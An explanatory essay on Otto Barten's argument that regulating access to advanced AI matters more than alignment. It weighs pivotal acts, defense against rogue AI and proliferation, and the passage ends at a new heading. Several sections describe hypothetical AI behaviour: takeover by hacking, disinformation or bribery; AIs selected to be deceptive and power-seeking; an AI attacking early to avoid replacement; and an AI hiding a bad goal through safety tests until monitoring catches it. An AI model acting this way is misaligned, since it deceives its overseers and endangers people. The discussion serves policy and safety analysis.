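# Otto Barten's argument that AI regulation may matter more than alignment

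## What does Barten's essay claim, and what does a reader need to know first?

Otto Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) is a short essay on how to keep advanced AI from wiping out humanity or permanently seizing control of it. Much of the work on that problem goes into alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Barten thinks that success at alignment would leave the danger largely in place. Even if one company builds a very powerful AI that behaves exactly as intended, another company, an army or a reckless start-up can later build one that doesn't. Humanity is safe only if nobody ever does, and Barten thinks regulation that restricts access to advanced AI has the best chance of stopping everyone who might. He concludes that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should put such regulation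 ahead of alignment research.

Barten argues for regulation by comparing it with two alternatives. One is a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that uses an early aligned AI to stop anyone from building an unaligned one. The other is an offense-defense balance so favorable that aligned AIs could fend off unaligned ones indefinitely. He considers all three options difficult, puts no probabilities on them, and calls his preference for regulation a personal bet. He still sees a use for alignment, since an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases or make everyone richer, but he would leave that work to industry and make it responsible for proving that the results are safe.

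### Barten and the Existential Risk Observatory

Barten came to the subject from energy engineering. He has degrees in theoretical physics and sustainable energy technology, according to the notes for the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, and he founded and sold a company in smart charging for electric vehicles. On the AI policy site of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Barten (2023) writes that he changed fields because he had come to think existential risks were even more important than climate.

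In May 2021 Barten started the Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation in Amsterdam that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its founding announcement, *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (2021), set a modest first target of raising the number of Dutch news articles that mention existential risk by at least 25% by early 2022. The foundation now also organizes events, does research and advises on policy. In January 2026 it and the campaign group PauseAI launched a website to track how close AI systems are to being able to take over (*Releasing TakeOverBench.com*).

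Since December 2022 the Observatory has also surveyed Americans, about 300 at a time, asking each to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts a person as aware of the risk if they list AI or something like "robots". Barten reports in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share rose from 7% in the first survey to 34% in the summer of 2026. A later post by otto.barten, his username on the discussion site LessWrong, has 55% in its title. He puts little weight on any single figure, because the method is rough and some respondents do not take the questions seriously, but he trusts the upward trend. In the essay, he gives growing public awareness as a reason to expect that regulation can succeed.

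Barten was arguing for government restrictions on AI in 2020, before the Observatory, the advocacy group he directs, existed. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he thinks the world needs advocacy most because he runs an advocacy group.

### The vocabulary

Barten wrote for readers who already knew the field, and he uses most of its terms without defining them.

Alignment, in the sense given above, is about intentions. If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, an aligned agent fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. An aligned AI can still be dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. Barten has sometimes used the word more broadly, to include the question of which values an AI should serve.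 His argument doesn't depend on which meaning is used, because it concerns AIs built by other people, which may be aligned in neither sense.

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most mental work. A single AGI could draft a contract, debug software and plan a laboratory experiment about as well as people who do these things for a living. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans. In a July 2023 TIME article titled *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, Barten and Meindertsma compare the gap between superintelligence and humans to the one between humans and insects. They also explain that AGI might lead to superintelligence because AI research is itself mental work. An AGI could produce a better AI, which could then do the same. In a 2026 note, Barten suggests that this process might stall well short of superintelligence,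 because such an AI can improve only its algorithms, while progress also takes computing power and data.

Barten's essay switches fairly freely between "AGI" and "superintelligence". His argument requires AI that could carry out a takeover if nothing stopped it, or takeover-level AI for short. Such a system would not have to beat humans at everything. Superb hacking and persuasion skills might be enough, even if it were poor at chemistry.

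An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if societies later rebuilt, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be, even if it killed few people.

A takeover happens when an AI, or people using one, gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Barten and Meindertsma suggest that a superintelligence could do this by hacking large parts of the internet and using the machines connected to it, by flooding social media with convincing falsehoods, or by earning or stealing money and paying people to do what it needs. Humanity could then go extinct as a side effect of whatever goal the AI was pursuing, much as farming has driven animal species extinct without anyone wishing them harm. Barten wrote in 2026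 that it would also be existential if very bad humans seized power through AI and kept it permanently.

Whether any AI could do this is a separate dispute. Barten's August essay assumes that one could, so it offers little to persuade someone who thinks takeover is impossible. The TIME article offers a chess analogy, in which nobody can predict Magnus Carlsen's moves but anyone can predict that he will win. A reader of the copy on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, objected that the smarter side does not always win if the other side starts from a better position. For example, an angry bear would beat a PhD in a cage match. Carlsen's strength is also known from thousands of games, whereas there is no record of wars between humans and AIs. The objection to the analogy is fair.

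A multipolar world is one in which many separate actors hold powerful AI, such as ten companies and four governments that each have takeover-level systems. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) describes an extreme version, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thinks this is especially likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Barten does not use the word "multipolar" in his essay, but the situation he worries about is a multipolar one.

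### What counts as "AI Regulation"

Barten defines regulation as any measure with "the capacity to limit any actor's access to advanced AI", even temporarily. A license that a government can refuse would qualify, and so would a treaty that bans certain training runs. Most product rules don't limit access in this way. A carmaker required to fit airbags, for example, can sell to anyone once it complies. A duty to publish safety reports would not meet Barten's definition on its own either, since a company could report faithfully and still build whatever it wanted.

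The TIME article gives more concrete examples. Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation training required, and would adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. They thought enforcement was realistic because only large companies and data centers could train such models. For the longer term, they suggested requiring manufacturers to make new consumer chips unusable for large-scale training and having authorities closely monitor the chips that remained usable.

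Rules of this type can keep almost everyone away from advanced AI, or they can keep the leading laboratories away too, which Barten calls an AI pause. He regards the two policies as closely related, because a state able to exclude thousands of actors could presumably exclude a handful more.

Barten's definition is broader than his conclusion requires. Read literally, it covers a one-month delay for a single firm, but he ultimately recommends regulation that could restrict access globally, for all actors, for as long as necessary. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an EA Forum post, distinguishes light-touch rules from an international agreement that bans superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. Barten argues for something close to such an agreement.

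Barten sees no reason to stop companies if they can show that they have made a safe and beneficial AGI. He wrote this in reply to a LessWrong commenter who had mistaken the essay for a case for banning AGI forever.

### Scope, and a likely misreading

Barten says his argument is mostly about existential risk from takeover and may or may not hold for other kinds. For instance, if a terrorist used an AI's advice to make a virus that killed everyone, no takeover would have occurred, and the essay does not settle what to do about such a risk.

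He also says that the essay is mostly about the "end game" and not about intermediate states. He doesn't define the phrase, but he insists that no one may *ever* build an unaligned powerful AI, so he fairly clearly means the question of what keeps people safe in the long run, once actors can build takeover-level AI. An alignment method that makes the next few models much safer therefore doesn't refute Barten, since he could accept it and still ask about the models that other people build later. A law that reduces accidents next year also does little to support him.

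Barten explains that the "wrong hands" could be anyone who might run powerful AI without safety measures, "either on purpose or by mistake". These "non-safe actors" include a laboratory that skips a safety step to save three weeks as much as a hostile state. In the typical case, the AI then pursues some goal without limit, and everyone loses control of it, including the people who switched it on. Criminals ordering an obedient AI to do terrible things are also a real danger, and people using AI can carry out a takeover, but this is not the main danger in the essay.

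Barten makes the general argument that if many actors can build superintelligence and nothing stops them, one of them will eventually build it unsafely. He gives no year for its arrival and no sequence of events, and he does not say which company or country would make the fatal mistake, so showing that a particular scenario is far-fetched does not refute the argument. A critic has to show that the number of capable actors will stay small, or that something other than regulation will stop them or limit the damage.

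### How Barten arrived at the position

Barten had defended a milder view in November 2020, in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* He named two ways to reduce existential risk to an acceptable level, alignment and postponing AGI until alignment succeeds. He thought alignment might succeed soon or never, and since nobody knew whether it would succeed in time, he wanted people to pursue both.

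The post grew out of a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, later well known for his forecasts of AI progress, who disagreed. Kokotajlo expected that a call for postponement would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. He also doubted that anyone could get a government to adopt useful rules. And he worried that if AGI research stopped while computer hardware kept improving, progress would be faster and more dangerous once research resumed. Barten answered that a separate group could do the campaigning, and that the possible gain was large enough to justify exploring an option of unknown difficulty. He admitted that the point about hardware needed more thought.

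One commenter was not satisfied with Barten's reply about the difficulty of regulation. The commenter wrote that calling useful regulation "rather difficult" was like calling time travel "rather difficult", and described the obstacles at length: rival lobbies, governments that distrust each other, secret projects, and the lack of an agreed meaning of "safe". Barten also listed the objection that a delay might bind only the most careful developers, and proposed a global treaty in response. The 2023 essay centers on the same worry about the other developers.

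In the comments, he explained that he doubted a purely technical solution because much of engineering, in his experience, is trial and error, and with AGI the first failure might leave no chance to try again. He added that he felt lonely, because everyone he had met either did not fear AI or believed in a technical fix and opposed regulation. He already guessed that an hour spent on postponing AGI did more good than an hour of safety research, except perhaps for talented researchers, but his reason was that so few people were working on postponement.

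Barten wrote the TIME article, published on 20 July 2023, with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI. By then Barten was calling for an immediate pause. They argued that developers should be allowed past the red line only after decisively solving the technical alignment problem and dealing with other matters, such as whose values the AI should follow. In the August essay, five weeks later, Barten's emphasis shifted to the need for restrictions even after alignment succeeds, because one developer's success does not bind the others. He later developed this argument in his proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would agree in advance to pause once the risks became unacceptable.

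Barten posted the essay on LessWrong on 24 August 2023 and copied it to the EA Forum the same day. As of about May 2025, the LessWrong listing for otto.barten showed 39 comments and 65 points, a score based on readers' votes. It was his highest-scoring post there, followed by the 2020 post with 27. The EA Forum copy, under the account name Otto, drew 14 points and two comments, while his summary of a study on communicating AI risk had reached 97 points on the same site. Votes are a weak guide to whether readers agreed, and many of the LessWrong comments were objections. Much of that thread was about the pivotal act, which Barten had described as out of fashion, and commenters disagreed about what the term meant.

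## Why would one aligned AI not be enough?

Barten begins with a laboratory that builds an aligned superintelligence. Over the following years, others learn to build superintelligences too, and eventually one of these developers, deliberately or by mistake, runs an unaligned system that takes over. The first laboratory's AI behaves well throughout but does nothing about other developers' AIs.

Much depends on how easily the ability to build powerful AI spreads. A latecomer can copy published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, or steal a finished model and run it without its safeguards. Barten's essay draws most on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He reasoned that GPUs, the chips that run most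 AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Even if the strongest actors all held back, weaker ones would gain the same ability later, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

The two-year figure is a forecast, and Barten's argument would still hold if the true figure were twenty. A longer gap would matter in practice, though. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a delay leaves time to regulate even if somebody eventually builds a dangerous AI, and thought that people can regulate fairly well when a threat doesn't arrive too fast. Barten's argument would have a bigger problem if the cost never fell. If takeover-level AI always took the resources of a superpower, only a few states could ever build it, and they could watch each other. Barten says that non-safe actors "abound", but he doesn't argue that the cost will fall.

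### An "evolutionary" problem

Barten calls AI existential risk "an evolutionary problem" and credits the idea to Yudkowsky, a book by Anthony Berglas, and a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The point he takes from Yudkowsky is rather different from what Berglas and Hendrycks argue.

Yudkowsky argues that building a harmless AI doesn't help, because it doesn't prevent a dangerous one. Barten accepts that some limited designs might be safe, if anyone can combine them with high intelligence. Examples are an oracle, which only answers questions, and a satisficer, which stops once it has done well enough. But someone else can still build an AI with an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and Barten expects that AI to kill people. Yudkowsky compares a harmless AI to a sponge, which is also very safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock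 example of a careless developer, from destroying the world six months later.

Hendrycks and Berglas mean natural selection literally. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet these conditions. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI has more options, so it will usually do better, and other companies will copy it. After many rounds, the most influential AIs are deceptive and power-seeking, even though nobody intended this. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

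Berglas goes further: he thinks AIs that are good at surviving will eventually displace those that spend effort on any other goal, whatever their designers wanted. This seems less certain, because a capable AI would have reason to keep its goals from drifting and to stop rivals while they were still weak.

*The Selfish Machine*, a critique of Hendrycks, disputes his comparison of AI development to natural selection. People can think ahead when they choose which AIs to copy, and they can select for docility and obedience, as breeders do with animals. Even a ruthless market might not favor selfish AIs then, although AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

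That is a reasonable objection to Hendrycks, but it mostly doesn't apply to Barten, whose argument assumes much less than natural selection. His dangerous AI only has to exist once, even if it is no fitter than the others and leaves no descendants. If breeders made 999 lines of AI docile and failed with one, Hendrycks would want to know whether the bad line spreads, whereas Barten would already be worried. "Evolutionary" is therefore a slightly misleading word for Barten's argument. A dike is a better comparison, since it keeps the land dry only if every stretch holds.

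### Three ways out

Barten thinks a pivotal act, lasting regulation or a defense that beats offense could stop this trajectory, and he admits the three overlap. A pivotal act carried out by a state would be an extreme and illegal form of regulation. If a state used aligned AIs to enforce an ordinary law, that would resemble a pivotal act but would probably be legal. He suspects the list is incomplete and would like someone to research what is missing.

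### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows what aligning one AI does and doesn't achieve. The example is an illustration and not Barten's, and the numbers are invented. Let N be the number of actor-years of access, meaning the number of actors with takeover-level AI multiplied by the years for which they have it. Let p be the chance that an actor runs an unaligned AI in a given year, and s the chance that such an AI succeeds in taking over. The chance that no takeover ever happens in the period is then

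(1 − p·s)^N

Suppose that 20 actors have access for 30 years, so N is 600. Each has a 1% chance per year of running an unaligned AI, and any such AI succeeds, so s is 1. A single actor has a 74% chance of getting through the 30 years without an accident, but all 20 have to, and the chance of that is about 0.2%.

| Case | N | p | Chance of no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 actors | 600 | 1% | 0.2% |
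| One of the 20 achieves perfect alignment | 570 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Regulation cuts access to three actors | 90 | 1% | 40% |
| All 20 adopt much better alignment methods | 600 | 0.01% | 94% |

The second row supports Barten. One actor's perfect alignment barely changes the result, because the other 19 carry on as before. The last row fits his argument less well, because it is also a success for alignment research and does far more good than cutting access to three actors. A method so cheap and convenient that every developer used it would lower p everywhere. Barten's list doesn't include this possibility. He would presumably answer that careless actors skip safety measures and malicious ones don't want them. The hundredfold improvement in the table does require nearly everyone to cooperate, and they probably wouldn't if the method doubled the cost of training.

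Alignment for everyone might also fail because the owners of aligned AIs could use them to attack each other. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to be aligned to take orders from the people in charge of them. If such AGIs proliferate and can rapidly improve themselves, their owners face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack even though all would be better off at peace. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AGI gets smarter and builds weapons. The result could be extinction or permanent dystopia if vicious people order an attack while better people hope for peace. The AI in this scenario does exactly what its owner says, whereas Barten's typical disaster involves an AI that its owners can't control. Better alignment methods wouldn't prevent Herd's scenario, so anyone who finds it plausible should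 distrust the 94%.

The 30-year horizon is arbitrary too. Over a thousand years, the 94% falls to about 14%, and the 40% falls to almost zero. At those rates, neither widely used alignment nor a club of three fairly careful actors is safe forever. This is why Barten wants regulation that could restrict everyone for as long as necessary, and doesn't think a smaller club is enough.

The formula assumes that the risk in each actor-year is independent of the others. Suppose instead that everyone uses the same alignment method, which has a 50% chance of working perfectly and a 50% chance of leaving each actor with a 2% risk per year. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of no takeover is now about 50% instead of 0.2%. Actors would also respond to each other. For example, a near miss might make them all more careful, or a race might make them all less careful. So the 0.2% shouldn't be read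 as an estimate. The comparison between the first two rows is more reliable, because perfecting one actor's AI changes almost nothing even with the shared method. Setting s at 1 also assumes that no defense succeeds, which some of Barten's critics would dispute.

### Does aligning an AGI reduce existential risk?

Barten's claim that without a pivotal act, aligning an AGI "would not reduce existential risk" is too strong if taken literally, because if anyone builds AGI, the first one has to be safe too. Yudkowsky puts most of the danger in this "first critical try" because a failure might leave no second chance, which is much the same reason Barten gave in 2020.

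Humanity has to survive the first AGI and then all the later ones, so the two chances multiply. Suppose the first has a 50% chance of taking over. If the chance of surviving the rest is 0.2%, as in the example, aligning the first raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%. But if good regulation has raised the chance of surviving the rest to 90%, the same alignment work raises the overall chance from 45% to 90%. Regulation that lets a few laboratories continue therefore makes it more important for those laboratories to succeed at alignment. Barten can avoid this conclusion only if the regulation is a full pause, so that there is no first AGI to align.

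EA Forum user rileyharris objected to the same sentence for another reason, arguing that even one aligned AGI might make the world a lot safer because it could help people detect and prevent other, power-seeking AGIs. Barten replied that an AGI could either prevent unaligned AGIs from being built or stop existing ones from causing extinction. He counted stopping existing ones as part of the offense-defense balance. He said that people would generally not want an AGI to prevent them from building AI, and that only a state could do so legally. He therefore classed rileyharris's suggestion as regulation with AI assistance, and conceded that this was realistic and "may reduce existential risk somewhat". He still thought that getting the regulation in place mattered more than developing what he considered a far-fetched way to enforce it.

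After that concession, Barten's claim is narrower and more defensible. An aligned AGI does little to reduce the later risk if other actors remain as likely to cause harm. It could help a lot if it reduced the number of actors, made their AIs safer, or helped people fight back.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's solution was to use the first aligned AGI to stop all the other actors from building an unaligned one. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that this has to happen while only one or a few actors have AGI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world, which the AGI might do by releasing tiny machines to find them.

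He doesn't advocate this. He considers it needlessly hard to align an AI for such a task, and uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also says that all known pivotal acts are too far outside acceptable political opinion to discuss. He thinks there are no weak pivotal acts, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other developer, and if people could do the job without a powerful AI, they could do it today. Barten adds that people can make more GPUs after the AI burns them, so it might have to keep destroying them indefinitely.

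One commenter on LessWrong called the idea of a pivotal act "borderline insanity", describing it as a laboratory giving a newborn AGI immense power and hoping that it chose something sensible. The commenter's deeper objection was political. Stopping people from building AGI means restricting their freedom, which a majority can do by agreeing on rules and enforcing them, or a minority can do by building a superweapon and imposing its will. The commenter put pivotal acts in the second category. Because military equipment also contains GPUs, destroying them in another country would be at least sabotage and possibly an act of war. If laboratories openly planned pivotal acts, the commenter expected them to race harder, because each would know that it had only one chance and would not trust the others with theirs.

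Other commenters replied that this misdescribed pivotal acts. They said that people who favor such acts want a definite plan for what the AI will do so that they don't have to defer to its judgment. These people look for the smallest act that would work, because a limited task requires less alignment than handing over the future does. Some hope a narrow system would be enough, such as one that is superhuman only at designing nanotechnology. One of the commenters thought that Barten's essay also misused the term, though much less.

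They are right about what Yudkowsky meant, but their correction answers only the complaint about deferring to an AI. The people whose chips melt would still have had no say, however carefully someone planned the act. The critic replied roughly this way, and added that an act small enough for a narrow AI would leave humans to work out the details, which are probably horribly complicated.

Another defense of melting all the GPUs was that the situation would justify it. If the world had coordinated well, nobody would be in a position to do it. Someone who can do it therefore knows that coordination has failed and that others may soon be able to kill everyone, and should choose the least bad outcome left. The critic answered that this attitude is how the race starts, since every laboratory can use the same justification. Both points seem partly right. The defense concerns what to do at the last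 moment, while the critic is worried about what people will do for years beforehand if they expect that moment to come.

Andrew Critch had made a similar case against planning for pivotal acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He thought the arguments for having one team forcibly shut down all other AGI projects were flawed, and that the conclusion harmed the institutions that embraced it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. This takes more coordination but involves less extreme risk. A commenter on Barten's essay likewise called the choice between regulation and a pivotal act a false dichotomy. Regulation could allow time to develop AI technologies that each reduce the risk a bit. These could then strengthen both regulation and defense, until their combined effect matched that of a pivotal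 act. The commenter admitted that this plan requires AI to improve fairly slowly, and that nobody had yet worked it out in realistic detail.

Barten wrote in 2023 that the pivotal act had gone "thoroughly out of fashion". In *Take Action*, Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now asks the international community to install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, policies and infrastructure required to shut down hazardous AI projects. That is much closer to Barten's position than to burning GPUs. Herd, however, writes in a later edit to his post that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act anyway, even if it is risky, because the dangers of proliferation are so obvious.

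### Barten's "gentle foom"

In August 2025 Barten proposed a pivotal act of his own in a post titled *We should think about the pivotal act again. Here's a better version of it* on the EA Forum and *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* on LessWrong. ASI is artificial superintelligence, and to "foom" is to improve very suddenly until no rival can compete. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and some were returning to the older idea that a new method might produce such a jump on modest hardware. Barten wrote that if this happened, everything would depend on alignment.

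Barten argues that the example of melting GPUs obscures the most important part of the plan. People would want to build new GPUs, and they would rebel if nobody explained why they couldn't. The AI would therefore have to suppress humanity forever, and while doing so it could prevent a rival AI in many ways besides destroying chips. He concludes that the core of the traditional pivotal act is social and oppressive rather than technical.

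Barten's alternative is a "gentle foom". The aligned superintelligence harmlessly demonstrates its abilities, warns the public that the next such AI might kill or suppress them all, explains that regulation could prevent this, and switches itself off. People then decide for themselves. He compares this to the work of his Observatory. He also asks researchers not to align a superintelligence to any particular set of values, because it would impose them on people who disagree.

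One reader thought a pivotal act was meant to buy time while nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence. Barten replied that somebody must be able to align it at least well enough for it to perform the act. This gives alignment research a larger role than he gave it in 2023, since regulation in this scenario results from one laboratory aligning its AI.

The gentle foom avoids the charge of coercion, but its outcome is less certain. An AI that burned the GPUs could at least enforce the result. After a demonstration, the AI is gone and governments must decide what to do. Some might conclude that they need a superintelligence before their rivals get one. People may also distrust the AI's message. In 2023, a commenter suggested that an aligned superintelligence might simply persuade people to do what was necessary, but noted that people might ignore it, knowing that an unaligned one could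 persuade them too. A harmless but overwhelming demonstration would be harder to ignore than an argument, but it would prove only that the AI was powerful.

In Barten's scenario, a superintelligence can emerge from relatively little computing power. Far more people could then build the next one, and regulators who rely on controlling large stocks of chips would have the most trouble stopping them.

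## Could aligned AIs protect people from unaligned ones?

Barten's essay discusses the option of defense in a single paragraph. He remarks that most people find it unrealistic and bets, without giving a reason, that offense will win. This is probably where his argument is most vulnerable. If well-behaved AIs could reliably stop badly behaved ones, it would matter much less that somebody eventually builds one. In the worked formula, defenders who stopped 99 takeover attempts in 100 would raise the chance of no takeover in 30 years from 0.2% to 94%, and nobody would have to lose access to AI.

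### A lead that latecomers can't close

A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argued that Barten's premise was false. An AI aligned well enough to do AI research and run factories and security forces could push technology to its limits, then build up industry using unclaimed resources in space. An unaligned AI that appeared later might match its scientific knowledge but would start with almost no resources, and the commenter thought it could never catch up.

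The commenter then argued that physical barriers, detection and sterilization could block biological weapons completely. A very rich defender could probably find any software flaw that a poor attacker could, and could field millions of drones and interceptors against each attempted nuclear attack. Some undiscovered technology might still let a small actor destroy a much larger civilization, but the civilization would discover it first and could ban it. On this view, a ban on further AGIs is necessary only if technical alignment has failed, which is close to the opposite of Barten's conclusion.

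Barten replied that an aligned AI does what people want, so it can't build an industrial base in space until people are ready to let it. He expected most people to find this "dead scary" and restrain the AI. Changing their minds might take a long time or prove impossible. He also thought that AI might become able to take over the world before it could build much industry in space, in which case the defense would come too late. Another commenter suspected that AI might forever remain "smart enough to kill us, not smart enough to save us".

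The first commenter answered that rivalry between states would force governments to decide. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each expects a devastating reply. A country whose industry grew explosively might soon be able to disarm its rivals safely, and its AIs and their developers could demonstrate this. Other governments would then have to either expand quickly themselves or agree with their rivals to hold back, and find ways to trust or verify that agreement. If they couldn't agree, every option would look scary and abrupt.

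This weakens Barten's point about public fear, since voters may be even more afraid of falling behind a hostile country. But it also makes the commenter's plan less attractive, because the lead that protects everyone from a rogue AI would leave every other country unable to resist the leader. The peaceful alternative is an agreement to hold back, which is close to what Barten calls regulation. The commenter didn't respond to Barten's point about timing, which is somewhat weaker if the lead doesn't depend on space. A commenter on the EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that growth on Earth alone could give one actor a decisive advantage.

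Barten later based a separate argument on public reluctance, in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*. Friendly AIs might stay on Earth because the companies, police forces or governments that control them have no mandate to go elsewhere. If a hostile AI escaped into space and found enough resources to build a decisive weapon, the defenders would lose. Barten generalizes this into a "minimum viable defense theorem". If resources can give someone a decisive advantage, defenders must mobilize enough of them to beat any weapon an enemy could build from the rest. He thinks the same holds for undiscovered science.

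One reader objected that large structures in space are fragile, so defenders on Earth could wreck them with few resources. Barten tended to agree, but thought an AI farther out could still gather enough resources. He suggests that people might respond with a pause, with a pivotal act, or by aligning friendly AIs with organizations that intend to expand. The commenter had proposed roughly the last of these in 2023. Both seem to think that a successful defense may need an enormous lead, though they seem to disagree about whether people would allow one.

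### How much stronger do the defenders have to be?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes a more modest case for defense in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah state. Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which attackers, defenders and ordinary businesses all use. Order holds today because its defenders have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI will multiply what both sides can do, perhaps unequally, but Barak sees no reason for the attackers' advantage to be infinite.

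The example of North Korea is less reassuring than it looks. Other countries failed to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, and they keep it weak partly through sanctions, which restrict what it can buy. Its ruler also presumably wants to stay alive, so threats work on him. Barak's defense also depends on who holds the computing power. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, he agrees that control over computing power would be crucial and hopes that this control will stay mostly with bodies that answer to the public. Some regulation of access to chips might therefore be part of a successful defense, and Barten allowed for this overlap in 2023.

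Barak also considers detection very important. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once but must escape monitoring every time. This gives some support to rileyharris's suggestion that one aligned AGI could help people detect others. Barten had counted such help as regulation with AI assistance.

A critic of Barak expected superintelligences to compress about a century of technological progress into five years. Defenders would then face many new lethal technologies in quick succession and have to cope with every one. A defense that is possible in principle isn't enough if nobody can carry it out, as was true of stopping an asteroid in 1825. In reply to a similar worry about biological threats, Barak said that 5,000 experts preparing a defense would have a good chance against 50 planning an attack. Another commenter thought attackers might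 have an advantage of well over 100 to one for some period. A further comment was that few people would take comfort in defeating an AI that had already killed 90% of humanity.

Some of Barak's critics still saw some hope for defense. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than humans. He guessed that defense wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage once technology reached its limits, although people might have to live in sealed environments. If he's right, the danger is greatest during some middle period before then. Barten could accept all of this, because his argument requires only that one unsafe actor succeed during that period. But the restrictions might then have to last only until defenses caught up, and Barten had wanted regulation that could continue indefinitely.

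The number of hostile AIs also matters. In an edit to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd concludes that humanity could survive, though not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments.

### Barten and Martin's study

Barten discussed the question at length in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), written with the AI governance researcher Sammy Martin. They reasoned from two hypothetical scenarios, without experiments or past takeovers to draw on. In one, an AI makes itself indispensable to the economy and government before it attacks. In the other, a less capable AI attacks early, perhaps because it expects its developers to replace it. They also rated the current balance between offense and defense in several domains, but called these ratings speculative.

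| Domain | Present balance | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favors offense | Whether defenders can detect and counter threats as fast as attackers create them |
| Cyber | Moderately favors offense | How fast attackers find flaws, and how fast defenders adopt better security |
| Information, whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Whether truth tends to prevail |
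| Information, individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions, and whether AI advisers can counter manipulation |
| Physical | Depends on context | How quickly defenders can respond, and whether attackers invent new weapons |
| Economic | Uncertain | How many resources an AI needs for a takeover, and whether it can get them illegally |

None of the six is rated as favoring defense. These ratings describe the present, though, and Barten and Martin are much less sure what will happen when both sides have takeover-level AI.

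They think having to obey the law would put defenders at a disadvantage. A hostile AI can steal money and break into computers, whereas the owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does. An AI security company could protect its clients' systems but would have few rights outside them. An AI police force would have to wait until someone broke a law on its own territory, and an AI army acting abroad might start a war. Some owners might also want their AI to take over, and would refuse permission to stop it. If a takeover broke no law, perhaps because the AI relied entirely on persuasion, nobody could lawfully prevent it.

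The handicap is probably real, but Barten and Martin may overstate how fixed it is. They acknowledge that a law-abiding AI might have more money, more credibility and the help of the authorities. Governments can also change the law in an emergency, and Barak points out that they quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Barten and Martin worry that looser rules for defensive AI would themselves be dangerous, and would be hard to pass unless the public already understood the risk.

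They also propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding out whether any single domain is sufficient. It is still a useful warning about the layered defense they recommend, in which safeguards cover the holes in one another. Suppose five independent safeguards each stop 80% of attacks. An attack that has to get past all five succeeds about three times in 10,000, but an attack that can avoid four of them succeeds one time in five.

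Barten and Martin's layers include defenses in each domain, safety testing and monitoring of AI systems, and tools that help leaders make decisions in a crisis. They give the example of an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests while hiding a bad goal. Separate monitoring systems detect its unusual activity, and people isolate it in time. The story shows how the layers would work together, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would be so easy to detect. Barten and Martin also doubt that people worried about existential risk could add much in some of these areas, because cybersecurity and biosecurity already have many experts and leaders will use helpful AI tools anyway.

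Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between offense and defense "remains uncertain", so humanity could still face an existential threat after solving alignment. This is a weaker claim than Barten's bet in 2023 that offense would win. The uncertainty is enough reason not to count on defense, but it doesn't show that defense will fail. They also say that a decisive advantage for defenders could reduce the need for measures like a pause.

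### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

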